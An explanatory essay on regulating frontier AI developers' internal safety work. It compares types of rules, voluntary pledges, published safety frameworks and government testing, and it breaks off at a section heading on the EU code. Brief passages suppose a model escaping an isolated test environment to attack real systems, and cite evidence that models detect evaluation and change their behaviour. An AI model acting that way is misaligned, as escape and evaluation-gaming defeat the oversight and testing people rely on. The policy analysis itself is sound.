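# Can regulators steer frontier AI developers' internal safety work through standards and goals?

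## How a regulator can act on a firm's own safety work

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) defines a frontier model as a highly capable one that could pose severe risks to public safety, for example by helping a non-expert make a biological or chemical weapon, enabling catastrophic cyberattacks or evading human control. The companies themselves do most of the work of looking for such abilities and guarding against them. They write their own safety policies, run their own tests and use their own evidence to decide whether to release a model.

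Governments have tried to direct AI developers' safety work by asking for pledges, endorsing codes of practice, making companies' own policies binding and requiring audits. Officials want a firm to put effort and judgement into safety, but the firm knows far more than they do about where its dangers lie. Regulators of food, chemicals, nuclear power and banking have long faced the same difficulty. Outside direction may increase a firm's safety effort, leave it unchanged while adding paperwork, or even reduce it.

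### What the work consists of, and why outsiders see it poorly

A developer's safety work begins with capability tests, in which its staff or invited outsiders measure whether a model can do something dangerous, such as find and exploit a flaw in widely used software. The developer's written policy, called a safety framework, sets out which abilities the developer treats as dangerous and how it tests for them. The framework also sets capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which the developer must apply stronger protection. That protection includes safeguards on use, such as training the model to refuse certain requests, filtering what users type, and closing abusive accounts. It also includes security, which means protecting the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) from theft and keeping a model under test away from outside systems. The developer then decides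 whether to release the model, to whom, and with which restrictions.

Anderljung and colleagues also wanted outside experts to scrutinise models, and wanted new risk assessments whenever significant new information about a model's abilities emerges after release. Some safety work isn't tied to a single model. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) gives the examples of handling secret algorithms and watching for insiders who might sabotage safety-critical systems.

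A regulator learns less from a test report than its author knows. Suppose two developers each report that a model failed a hacking test. One gave the model good software tools, let it try fifty times and had engineers spend a week trying to get its best performance, while the other ran the test once with careless instructions. The reported results are the same, and only someone who knows how such tests go wrong would know what to ask. According to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), developers have more information than regulators and get it earlier, and some of their knowledge is tacit and may be hard to share even when the law requires it.

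This information asymmetry involves two separate problems. Hidden risk is a danger the regulator does not know about, such as a model ability that nobody outside the company has noticed. Hidden conduct is behaviour the regulator cannot observe, such as skipping a test or documenting a control that nobody operates. Disclosure duties and independent testing help against hidden risk. To address hidden conduct, a regulator needs logs, inspections, penalties for false records and protection for employees who speak up. Even an entirely honest firm can carry risks it does not know to disclose because, as Anderljung and colleagues stressed, dangerous abilities may arise unexpectedly and escape the firm's own tests. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that a model's abilities are hardest to establish while training is still under way.

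### Four ways to secure a test environment

To measure a model's hacking skill, a developer has it attack practice targets on an isolated group of machines. If the isolation fails, the model may attack real systems. A regulator that wants developers to maintain this isolation can use four kinds of instrument.

A prescriptive rule specifies the measure a firm must take, for example that no machine in the test environment may be connected to the internet. An inspector can check that quickly with a network diagram. But the rule may no longer fit if a realistic test requires the model to download software, or if the model finds a way out through a shared internal service that the drafters did not think of. A firm can then disconnect its machines from the internet, as the rule requires, and still be exposed.

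An outcome-based rule sets a required result, such as that no model under test may reach a system outside the test environment. The firm can use any method to achieve it, including one invented after the rule was written. But in this case the regulator has to rely on the firm's own monitoring or a complaint from the victim to learn of a breach, and a year without known escapes is weak evidence of safety if the firm tests rarely or logs badly.

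Management-based regulation requires the firm to analyse how a model might get out, write a plan to block those routes, follow the plan and revise it after failures. The firm decides what the plan contains. The regulator examines whether the analysis is serious and whether the firm's practice matches it, which takes more skill than checking a physical detail such as whether a cable is present.

Soft pressure needs no statute and carries no legal penalty. A minister can ask developers to pledge to isolate their tests, or an institute can publish a comparison of those that do. Officials may offer early contact to cooperative firms and say that legislation will follow if nothing improves. A firm can, however, drop a promise it finds too expensive.

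In *Management-Based Regulation* (2003), Coglianese and Lazer distinguish the three legal instruments by the stage of a firm's activity at which each intervenes. Management-based rules apply to the firm's planning, prescriptive rules (which they call technology-based) to its actions, and outcome-based rules to what it produces. Regulators often combine them. For example, the US Department of Agriculture requires meat plants to plan against contamination and also tests for *Salmonella* and *E. coli* against set limits.

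### When each instrument fits

Coglianese and Lazer advise regulators to choose a type of rule based on what they can measure and how much firms and their technology vary. If officials can measure the outcome they care about, or a good proxy for it, at reasonable cost, an outcome-based rule is workable and lets firms find the cheapest way to achieve that outcome. If firms are similar and their technology changes little over time, a regulator can find out what works and prescribe it. The case for management-based regulation is strongest where neither condition holds, because the firms' advantage in knowledge is then greatest. Its benefit depends on whether the regulator can get firms to include public goals in their plans and then carry the plans out.

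*Leashes, not guardrails* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) places AI among the cases where neither condition holds. Coglianese and Crum think it unrealistic to regulate AI as a whole through uniform design rules or performance tests, because AI systems differ in structure, training data and use, they change quickly, and their harms range from car crashes to discrimination in hiring. They would instead require a firm to document what a system is for, identify how it could fail, run a continuing cycle of planning, acting, checking and correcting, and open its records to regulators or auditors. These requirements could include red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Coglianese and Crum would still allow specific rules where the right answer is plain. For example, a law might require a chatbot to give crisis line details to someone who asks how to harm themselves.

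Much of this argument rests on the variety of AI in general, but frontier developers are a much narrower group. Ball and Ramakrishnan count five to ten of them in the United States, and rivals copy one another's methods fast. The similarity between these firms makes prescription look more feasible than Coglianese and Crum's survey of AI uses would suggest. The harder problem for prescription is that the technology changes. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. That same month, OpenAI released o1, a model that performs better when it can use more computing power to answer a question. The smaller version, o1-mini, could outperform many frontier models at coding and mathematics, and Ball and Ramakrishnan judge that it almost certainly would have fallen outside the bill. The bill's threshold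 determined which models the law would cover, not which precautions a firm had to take, but a prescribed precaution can become outdated in the same way.

Outcomes are also hard to use, because a mass-casualty attack carried out with a model's help is too rare to serve as a measure, and by the time one happens the rule has failed. In The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate Artificial Intelligence*, Coglianese asked how safe is safe enough, and doubted that regulators could often devise clear tests for algorithms and then monitor the results. An escape from a test environment would suit an outcome-based rule better, because it is a definite event that can be detected with good logs. The best instrument may therefore differ between parts of a developer's safety work. Coglianese and Lazer allow for this, since a regulator can ask their two questions about each component of a problem separately.

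Food safety illustrates how much work management-based regulation still requires of the regulator. US rules from the 1990s required processors to identify hazards at each stage of production, set limits at the points where they could control them, and keep records. The Food and Drug Administration could visit each fish processor only once a year, to look at a single product line, and about half the time that line was not running, so the inspector read paperwork instead. Three years in, Coglianese and Lazer report, most fish processors still had plans that broke the rule. Meat plants had government inspectors on site continuously, but those inspectors could judge only whether a plant followed its plan, not whether the plan was any good. Officials in the two largest inspection offices thought reviewing all the plans could take up to five more years. Still, Coglianese and Crum cite later studies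 that found less foodborne illness after such rules came in, and less toxic air pollution in states with pollution-planning laws.

*From Principles to Rules* (2024), an analysis of how to regulate frontier developers, argues that regulators are better placed to assess a company's practices than to write detailed rules. But assessing a safety plan takes expertise too, as the experience of the meat inspectors suggests. Because there are only a handful of frontier developers, compared with thousands of meat plants, a government could study every plan closely if it can hire people with the right skills. It could also leave the checking to private auditors, as proposals for "regulatory markets" would, though Coglianese and Lazer point out that auditors paid by the firm have some reason to be lenient.

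### Overseeing self-regulation

Management-based regulation is a form of meta-regulation, in which the government oversees how firms regulate themselves. Braithwaite (1982), in *Enforced Self-Regulation*, proposed an early version to combat corporate crime, arguing that modest increases in enforcement budgets were unlikely to bring corporations under control. A decade later, Ayres and Braithwaite (1992), in *Responsive Regulation*, developed the idea into a general theory. Under enforced self-regulation, each firm must write its own rules, and a public authority ratifies them. The firm enforces them first, and the state does so if the firm fails to. An AI developer would draft its own standard for isolating tests, the regulator would approve it or send it back, and breaches of the developer's standard would be subject to public enforcement.

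Ayres and Braithwaite combined this with the enforcement pyramid, a scale of escalating sanctions. The regulator begins with persuasion, moves up if a firm resists, and moves back down once the firm cooperates. *Brief book review* (2020), on the blog Regulatory Frontlines, lists the upper steps as civil penalties, then criminal penalties or the loss of a licence. Ayres and Braithwaite argue that the more severe the top sanction is, the less often a regulator will have to use it.

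It is doubtful that such a pyramid would work well in frontier AI. Where the law doesn't require a licence, a regulator has none to withdraw, and a government that relies on a few developers may hesitate to shut one down. A firm that expects this hesitation will take the threat less seriously. The regulator also needs to see how a firm behaves before it can escalate in response. Officials who work closely with so few companies may also come to share their views, a risk that Ayres and Braithwaite wanted to reduce by giving citizens' associations a role in the process.

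The German legal scholar Gunther Teubner (1983) made a more theoretical argument for restraint in *Substantive and Reflexive Elements in Modern Law*. He described modern society as a set of semi-autonomous subsystems and thought that law should stop taking responsibility for the results each one produces. What he called reflexive law only sets up and corrects the procedures by which the subsystems regulate themselves. Applied to a company, this means that a statute can require a safety committee, oblige it to hear dissent and specify who must sign a release decision, but cannot determine what the committee members find convincing.

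Blankenburg replied in *The Poverty of Evolutionism* that new procedures have in the past brought more substantive rules with them and have not replaced the old ones. If he is right, a light duty to plan may become more prescriptive. Officials who struggle to tell a good plan from a bad one will be tempted to list what every plan must contain, and each required item reduces the firm's flexibility, which was the reason for choosing this instrument.

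### What the firm stands to lose

All the legal instruments depend on some consequence for the firm that ignores them. Take a firm that counts only fines. It adopts a precaution costing *c* if

*p* × *F* ≥ *c*,

where *p* is the chance that the regulator detects and punishes the omission and *F* is the fine. To put invented figures on it, let a properly closed test environment cost $2 million more than a loose one, let the fine be $10 million and let *p* be 10 per cent. The expected fine is $1 million, so the firm goes without. The regulator could close the gap by doubling either the fine or the chance of detection, and on paper the two are equivalent. But hidden conduct keeps *p* low. If inspectors can rarely tell a closed environment from a loose one and *p* is 1 per cent, the fine has to reach $200 million before the precaution pays.

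Real firms have other reasons to be careful. Suppose a loose environment carries a 2 per cent chance of an outside incident that someone traces to the firm, costing it $40 million in damages and lost customers. Avoiding that risk is worth $0.8 million to the firm. Suppose also that its engineers believe in isolating their tests, and that managers would pay $1.5 million to avoid overruling them and losing some of them. Reputation, liability and the engineers' convictions are then worth $2.3 million together, which is enough for the firm to take the precaution without a fine.

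Even this longer sum leaves out several things. The firm's loss is limited to what courts award and what it can pay, while the harm to others may be many times larger. Its incentive to prevent harm also depends on whether the harm can be traced to it. Coglianese and Lazer observe that food companies have a strong commercial reason not to poison their customers, but that this reason weakens because contamination is hard to trace to a particular plant. The formula also treats the company as a single decision-maker. Coglianese and Nash, in *Using Public Law to Shape Private Organizations*, contrast the managerial approach with the view of firms as rational "black boxes" that respond to the risk of penalties. In a real company, the decision may depend on who has the authority to stop a launch and whether the person who knows about the leak takes part.

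The formula also assumes that the firm has already found the precaution and knows its cost. Coglianese and Lazer drop this assumption in a two-stage model. A firm first decides whether to pay for planning, without knowing what it will find, and then decides whether to carry out the plan. Without regulation, it plans if the expected gain exceeds the cost of planning, and it carries out the plan if the actual gain is positive. Sometimes a firm expects planning to be a waste when it would in fact pay, and then a duty to plan is enough. Massachusetts relied on this in a law that requires heavy users of toxic chemicals to study how to use less of them, but not to act on the study. In one survey, about 80 per cent of facilities said they had carried out at least some of the projects they identified.

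A regulator that enforces whatever plans firms choose to make can discourage them from looking for problems. Coglianese and Lazer imagine a firm with a 10 per cent chance of finding a change worth $1 million to it. Its expected gain is $100,000, so it will look if the search costs less than that. Now add a 10 per cent chance of finding a change that benefits only the public and that the regulator will force the firm to adopt, at a cost of $2 million. This lowers the expected gain by $200,000, to a loss of $100,000, and the firm stops looking. A developer has the same reason to avoid voluntary capability tests if they could trigger an expensive legal duty. If it tests anyway, it has a motive to hide awkward results from the regulator. Coglianese and Lazer conclude that a regulator that requires firms to carry out their plans must also require at least some planning, if only to make the planning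 visible.

### How outside direction can displace initiative

Outside direction displaces a firm's initiative when it causes the firm to stop doing safety work it would have done unprompted. In symbolic compliance, by contrast, the firm meets a requirement on paper without changing its practice. In the planning model, displacement results from the firm's calculations. Two other mechanisms could displace initiative even where nobody in the company is trying to avoid a cost.

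One is crowding out, in which outside control or payment weakens people's own motivation. Psychologists and economists have looked for it in experiments. In the invented case above, the engineers' conviction was worth $1.5 million and decided the outcome. Suppose that once inspectors and fines arrive, the engineers see isolation as a matter for the compliance department rather than a point of professional pride, and their conviction shrinks to $0.1 million. The fine adds $1 million but the loss of conviction removes $1.4 million, so the total drops to $1.9 million, just under the cost of the precaution. If conviction had only halved, the firm would still have taken the precaution. Regulation can also have the opposite effect, since an engineer who wants to delay a test can cite a rule.

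The other mechanism is that the required minimum becomes the target. Managers budget for what the law requires, and a safety team that wants more has to explain why the legal standard is not enough. Coglianese and Lazer describe a similar effect in pollution control, where firms that must install a particular technology may come to rely on it and neglect changes that would reduce their use of toxic chemicals. Coglianese and Crum warn that firms under looser duties may also "go through the motions" of analysis and planning if oversight does not continue. *From Principles to Rules* leaves open whether developers' poor incentives favour detailed rules, because regulators cannot trust developers with broad principles, or broad principles, because developers will treat detailed rules as a box-ticking exercise.

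A minimum standard may still improve safety work at the weakest firms, which makes its total effect hard to judge. For example, four developers might have one, two, six and seven engineers working on the isolation of tests when a law sets a minimum of four. If the two small teams grow to four and the two large ones shrink to four, the total stays at sixteen. A regulator who looked only at compliance would record an improvement, from two compliant firms to four, and would miss that the two most experienced teams had lost five people between them.

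## Voluntary pledges and government testing by agreement

Governments began with voluntary measures. In July 2023 the Biden administration announced eight commitments by seven AI companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI), and nine more companies had joined by July 2024. Companies made further promises at an international summit in Seoul in May 2024 and at the White House in September 2026. Meanwhile, British and American officials arranged to test some models themselves, with the developers' consent.

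### What the companies promised

In the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies agreed to have insiders and outside experts attack their models before major releases, to share information about dangers with one another and with governments, and to protect unreleased model weights. They also agreed to reward outsiders who reported flaws, label AI-generated sound and images, and publish what their models could and could not do. Finally, they committed to research societal risks and to use AI on problems such as cancer and climate change.

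Some of these promises are precise enough to check, such as the one to limit access to the weights to people whose job requires it. It is much harder to say what would break a promise to "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams". Where the July text mentioned particular models, it covered only those more powerful than the current industry frontier. Read literally, it promised nothing about a new model slightly behind the best one. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, note that the version for the September 2023 signatories instead compared each new model with the same company's previous best.

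Nobody was assigned to check whether the companies kept their commitments, and the document set no penalty for breaking them. The administration called the commitments a first step towards binding law, and the companies intended to keep them until such law came into force. The main risk for a company that neglected its commitments was therefore future legislation. The pledges stayed in place, but the prospect of legislation faded after January 2025, when President Trump ordered officials to terminate his predecessor's measures to regulate advanced models (Klare, 2026, *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*).

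The Seoul promises were narrower but more demanding. Sixteen companies, including firms from China, France, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates, signed the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, held in France in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable, explain how the company would keep risk below them, and describe what it would do if it could not. In the extreme case, the signatories committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

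Anyone could check whether a company had published a framework by the deadline, but it was harder to check whether the company followed it. Signatories could withhold details that would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information, though they were supposed to share more with their home governments "as appropriate". The text required that it be possible to assess whether a model had crossed a threshold, but it didn't specify who would make the assessment. Companies could also change their approach later if they explained the change publicly. The text specified no consequence for a company that missed the deadline or ignored its own framework.

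The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September 2026, covers how companies organise their internal safety work. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, companies should monitor their models' abilities and behaviour during training and use, and make sure the models do not break into other systems. An internal team and then an external auditor or evaluator should check that these controls work. An independent committee of the board should receive the reports, including the auditor's findings, and see that the company fixes any problems. None of these four layers requires a company to publish anything or to stop.

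Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* notes that nobody can enforce it in court. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting and did not sign. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed but told reporters it was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility". The text leaves room for later laws. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a client note from the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes the accord as a shift to a lighter approach than the president took in June.

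The audit could have given the accord more force than the earlier pledges, but each company can choose its own auditor. The signatories agreed on no common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, called the arrangement a giant loophole and asked who would audit the auditors. Her firm, Schellman, sells accredited AI assurance, so she has a commercial interest in the answer.

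Officials added deadlines in December. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported that, after the meeting, the White House said the companies had agreed to hire an external auditor and form an internal team by 31 December 2026. They also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and would "aim" to have a board committee review compliance by the same day. The deadlines make it easy to check whether a company has appointed an auditor, but it will be much harder for outsiders to see whether the auditor finds anything and whether the company then acts.

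### Scoring the 2023 pledges

Wang and colleagues scored all sixteen companies that signed the 2023 pledges. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, based on the pledges' wording, and looked for evidence that each company itself had published by the end of 2024. Two of the four researchers separately scored each of the 480 company-indicator pairs. Their scores matched for 363 pairs, about three-quarters, and the whole team settled the rest. Much of the initial disagreement arose because the promises were vague.

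The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent, or 25 of the 30 indicators, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Apple, which had signed a year after the first group, came last with 13. All sixteen companies earned the point for reporting what their models can do, which they have commercial reasons to do anyway. None earned the point for helping citizens understand the technology.

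Companies scored worst on the security of model weights. Eleven of the 16 scored zero and none scored full marks. Wang and colleagues give the average as 17 per cent in their abstract and 22.9 per cent in their results, but only the lower figure is possible. Each company could earn three points, and none earned all three, so the five that scored above zero earned at most ten of the 48 available points, or 20.8 per cent. The best result, 92 per cent for labelling generated sound and images, is inflated because half the companies made no models that generate them and received the points automatically. The other half averaged 84 per cent.

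A company that scored zero may still have acted, because only one of the eight commitments included a promise to publish reports, and a company may have good reasons not to describe how it guards its weights. A company could also earn a point without following good practice, because Wang and colleagues gave credit for any constructive step that met a minimum standard, even if the company also did something that worked against the same goal. Meta, for example, earned the point for protecting children through its partnerships with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. Tim Fist, a fellow at the Center for a New American Security, raised the same problem with the security promises when the companies made them, saying that doing something on paper differs greatly from doing it well enough to reduce a serious risk (CNAS, 2023).

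The scores also cannot show what effect the pledges had. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 per cent, and the eight that signed in September averaged 45. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, averaged 74 per cent, and the other companies averaged 41. Wang and colleagues suspect that the earliest signatories already worked in ways that suited the commitments. If they are right, these firms would have done much of the work behind their high scores without a pledge. To measure an effect, a researcher would need to know each company's practices before July 2023 or find a set of similar companies that never signed, but the White House had recruited most of the obvious candidates for that comparison.

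The companies had promised to work towards sharing information with governments, and one clearer sign of movement is that Anthropic and OpenAI later signed agreements that let the American institute examine their models. Only these two companies received the point for sharing with government. All sixteen companies were members of the institute's research consortium, but this did not count because Wang and colleagues found no evidence that companies gave the government non-public information through it.

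### Frameworks before and after Seoul

The Seoul pledge is easier to test because it required a specific document by a specific date. Three companies had already published one. Anthropic released its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI followed in December with its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework a few days before the summit. These frameworks cannot count as results of the Seoul pledge, though later revisions might.

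That leaves thirteen of the original sixteen signatories. By December 2025, seven of them had published a framework, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025): Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft, Naver and xAI. METR is a non-profit that tests AI models and first proposed such policies in 2023. Inflection, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu had not published one. IBM had summarised its existing governance practices and Samsung had published a framework for AI on its devices, but METR did not count either. Two companies that joined the pledge later, Magic and NVIDIA, had also published frameworks.

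The deadline seems to have prompted companies to publish their frameworks. In March 2025, a month after the summit in France, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed seven companies that had agreed to the commitments but had not published a framework. By December the list was down to six, because NVIDIA had published one. So nearly all the frameworks that the pledge had produced by December were already out by the deadline. Companies that missed it felt little pressure afterwards. The seven that did publish may have had other motives, such as preparing for European rules or reassuring large customers, but a common deadline plausibly explains why so many frameworks appeared in so short a time.

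METR also recorded which of nine elements each framework contained. The counts below come from its tally.

| Framework | Elements present, of nine | Elements absent |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI | 9 | None |
| G42, Meta, Microsoft | 9 | None |
| Amazon | 8 | Conditions for halting development |
| Magic | 7 | Conditions for halting deployment; testing for full capability |
| xAI | 6 | Conditions for halting development; testing for full capability; timing of tests |
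| Naver | 5 | Capability thresholds; weight security; conditions for halting development; testing for full capability |
| NVIDIA | 5 | Capability thresholds; conditions for halting deployment; testing for full capability; timing of tests |
| Cohere | 4 | Capability thresholds; conditions for halting deployment or development; testing for full capability; timing of tests |

The frameworks from the three companies that had published before Seoul contain all nine elements, while those from the nine later companies average just under seven. The Seoul signatories had expressly promised several of the missing elements. Three frameworks lack capability thresholds, and four lack conditions for halting development. Cohere met the deadline with a document that lacks both, and its list of risks includes malware and unlawful discrimination where other companies write about mass-casualty weapons.

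A policy can include every element and still meet only a low standard. G42, a technology group in Abu Dhabi, includes as many elements as Anthropic, but METR warns that developers' policies differ substantially despite their common elements. xAI gets credit for thresholds that it says it "may utilize". OpenAI compares the help a model gives a novice in making a biological weapon with the help available from 2021 tools, while Google DeepMind considers how much extra harm to expect compared with a world without generative AI. Two companies could therefore test equally dangerous models and only one find that its model had crossed its threshold. METR also has an interest in these policies, because it offers to help developers write them.

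Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, assessed six whole governance arrangements, ranging from sentencing software in American courts to the voluntary commitments of AI laboratories. He rated each as strong, adequate, strained or failing on six dimensions drawn from political theory. For accountability, he required that outsiders can observe what the company does, that some body can make it justify itself, and that the same body can impose consequences. A published framework partly meets the first requirement. Rost regards the voluntary commitments as the weakest institutional design in his sample, but he was the only rater, and he says he cannot separate the effect of weak institutions from that of very capable AI with six cases.

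### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic made the most demanding voluntary promise. Its Responsible Scaling Policy paired each capability threshold with safeguards that had to be ready when a model reached it. One threshold was the ability to significantly help someone with a basic technical education make and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. If a model reached a threshold before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would hold back and, if necessary, stop developing the model.

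Such a promise is easy to keep while the safeguards keep up with the models. It becomes harder when a company has a valuable model, lacks the protection it said it would need, and has rivals about to release something similar. The company itself decides whether to keep the promise, and it can avoid openly breaking it by changing the policy first.

In February 2026 Anthropic issued version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, completely rewritten around roadmaps for its safety work and reports on the risks of its models. The new version dropped the pledge to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor and the newsletter Transformer reported that month that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The company argued that if a careful developer stopped while others continued with weaker protections, the least careful developers would set the pace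 and the world could end up less safe. It also argued that a developer that stopped would lose its place at the frontier and the chance to do safety research on the most capable models.

An example with invented figures illustrates this argument. Suppose two equally advanced developers each consider a six-month pause. If both pause, each loses $1 billion in delayed sales but values the reduction in risk at $4 billion, for a net gain of $3 billion. If only one pauses, it loses $5 billion in sales as customers move to its rival. The rival still builds the dangerous model, so each company values the reduction in risk at only $1 billion. The company that paused is $4 billion worse off, while its rival gains $6 billion from the extra sales and reduced risk. Each company therefore does better by carrying on, whatever the other does, so neither pauses and both miss the $3 billion gain.

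A company with a year's lead, by contrast, can stop for six months without losing many customers, and no other developer will reach the dangerous level in that time. If the pause again costs it $1 billion and brings a reduction in risk worth $4 billion, the company gains by pausing alone. Anthropic's new condition follows this reasoning, which is sound for a company with a lead. But if two developers are equally advanced and both adopt the condition, neither will ever pause, even though both would prefer a joint pause to a race. A promise to stop if the other stops too would serve them better, but they would need a way to verify each other's conduct, and none of the pledges provides one.

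Transformer headlined its account "The end of voluntary pauses". Critics argue that the old pledge was meant for a close race, when developers are most tempted to skip safeguards, and that the new condition removes the pledge in that very situation. Anthropic also judges for itself how large its lead is. Some critics had predicted this a year earlier, when frameworks published for the Seoul deadline included marginal-risk clauses, which let a developer relax its safeguards because a rival's model already poses a similar risk. In Anthropic's defence, the company made the change openly, and a promise it did not expect to keep would have misled anyone who relied on it.

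It isn't clear whether the change is consistent with the commitments Anthropic signed in Seoul. The commitment not to develop a model whose risks cannot be kept below the thresholds has no exception for competition. But the commitments also let companies change their approach if they explain why publicly, and Anthropic did explain. No body has the authority to settle the question. Anthropic can also revise its own rules freely. METR's *Published company policies* lists four more versions after the change, two in April 2026, one in May, and then version 3.4.

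In September 2026 Amodei called on the whole industry to improve its models more slowly, and promised outside evaluators permanent access to his company. That fits the reasoning of version 3.0, since he was asking for restraint that would bind competitors too. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) accept in *Who Can Say No?* that a company pausing alone could lose years of work without making the world safer. They still want each developer to name a person who can stop a model, say when that arrangement took effect, and report whether anyone has used or tested it. A company could do this without slowing down, so competition is not a good reason to refuse.

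### Testing by agreement

Government testing lets someone other than the developer assess the model. Britain set up an institute for this in November 2023 and now calls it the AI Security Institute. The American counterpart, housed in the Commerce Department's standards agency, was called the AI Safety Institute until June 2025, when the department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Neither can compel a company to hand over a model. Anthropic and OpenAI signed memoranda with the American institute in August 2024. According to Wang and colleagues, these let its staff work directly with the companies' models to assess risks.

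What testers can learn depends on the type of access and the amount of time they get. With the finished product, they can test whether a determined user could get past its safeguards. To find out how capable the underlying model is, they need a version that does not refuse dangerous requests. A hurried test can also miss problems that a thorough one would find. If an agreement gives testers only a few days with the finished product, their report can be reassuring even when the model is dangerous.

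Rost points to evidence that recent models can detect when someone is evaluating them and adjust their behaviour, and he argues that even complete access to the weights and training records would not solve this. An institute may therefore report its test results accurately and still be wrong about how the model behaves in use.

The two institutes tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before their release in late 2024, and published joint reports on both. But publication has depended on cooperation. Testers work with confidential material, and a detailed account of a weakness could help an attacker if it were published before the weakness was fixed, so companies can expect to see findings before publication and to ask that details stay private. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether a report is short because the institute found little or because it left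 a lot out.

Some findings have led companies to change their safeguards. OpenAI wrote in September 2025 that the American institute had found two previously unknown security weaknesses in its ChatGPT agent, which carries out tasks on a computer, and that OpenAI had fixed them within one business day. Anthropic reported the same month that attacks devised by government testers had led it to restructure part of its protection against misuse. These accounts come from the companies, which chose what to disclose. Both changes also improved the product, so they served the companies' interests as well as the public's. Neither company described delaying a release because of an institute's finding, which would be a much harder test of the arrangement.

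If a company withdraws, the institute loses access to that company's unreleased models and can study only what the public can buy. Its staff also get less practice with the newest systems, which makes them less useful to the companies that remain. The developer loses some free expertise and goodwill. Because the institute has more to lose, officials have a reason to avoid a public quarrel, even if no company ever threatens to leave. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that outsiders at most laboratories can ask questions, warn or publish, but cannot stop anything. An institute that needs to be invited back has less freedom to publish than an academic who tests a model after its release.

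In return, governments can offer specialist knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks that a company cannot easily hire for or legally possess. A developer that worries about misuse will want that knowledge, so the bargain is strongest in areas where the government holds secret information.

### The federal order of June 2026

The White House tried to build on this advantage with *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order that Trump signed on 2 June. It deals mainly with cybersecurity. It gave officials 60 days to create a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks, and to set the level of ability at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles signals intelligence, decides which models qualify. The standards agency that houses the civilian testing institute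 has only a consulting role.

Within the same 60 days, officials had to design a voluntary framework with the developers. A company can ask the government whether a model it is building qualifies. If it does, the company can give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners. Anthropic was already distributing its powerful Mythos model to a small group of partners, such as big technology companies and banks. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic added 150 organisations to the group on the day of the order.

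The 30 days are a maximum, so a company could grant two days and stay within the framework. The period ends when trusted partners receive the model, which may be well before the public does. The order does not prevent the developer from using the model internally while officials examine it, or from releasing it after an alarming result. It also states that it does not authorise any mandatory licence or approval before release.

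Companies had some influence on these terms. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that under an earlier draft, the government would have asked for 90 days of access. According to a consultant cited by PPC Land, Trump was due to sign the stricter version in late May but delayed after objections from the industry, including from Sacks. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI welcomed the final order as an important step. A voluntary scheme needs terms that companies will accept, and the drafters cut the proposed testing time by two-thirds before this one began. They may have gained wider participation in return, but there are no public figures on how many developers take part.

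Even the framework itself was still confidential in September. On 9 September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation published *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), which urged Trump to release the framework. There is a reasonable case for keeping the tests secret, because a developer that knew the exact tasks could train its model to do badly on them, and attackers could learn which methods worry the government. Secrecy about the rules of the process is harder to justify. A writer for Tech Policy Press proposed that officials keep the detailed tests classified but publish a simple measure, of computing power or ability, so that developers know when to expect a review. Export controls already work in a similar way, with published limits on processor speed.

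A public measure would let outsiders see which new models should have gone through the process. They would still need a record of which ones did, how long officials had with each, and what the developer changed afterwards. Without that record, outsiders couldn't tell whether a company had fixed a serious flaw at the government's request or ignored the request.

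## The European Union's code of practice

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in 2024, places broad duties on developers of the most capable models. The EU then asked companies to help work out how to comply. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 lets developers show that they meet those duties, and each company that signs it writes its own safety framework along the lines the code sets. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to investigate and fine developers, a power nobody had under the White House and Seoul pledges.

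### A law, a code and a framework

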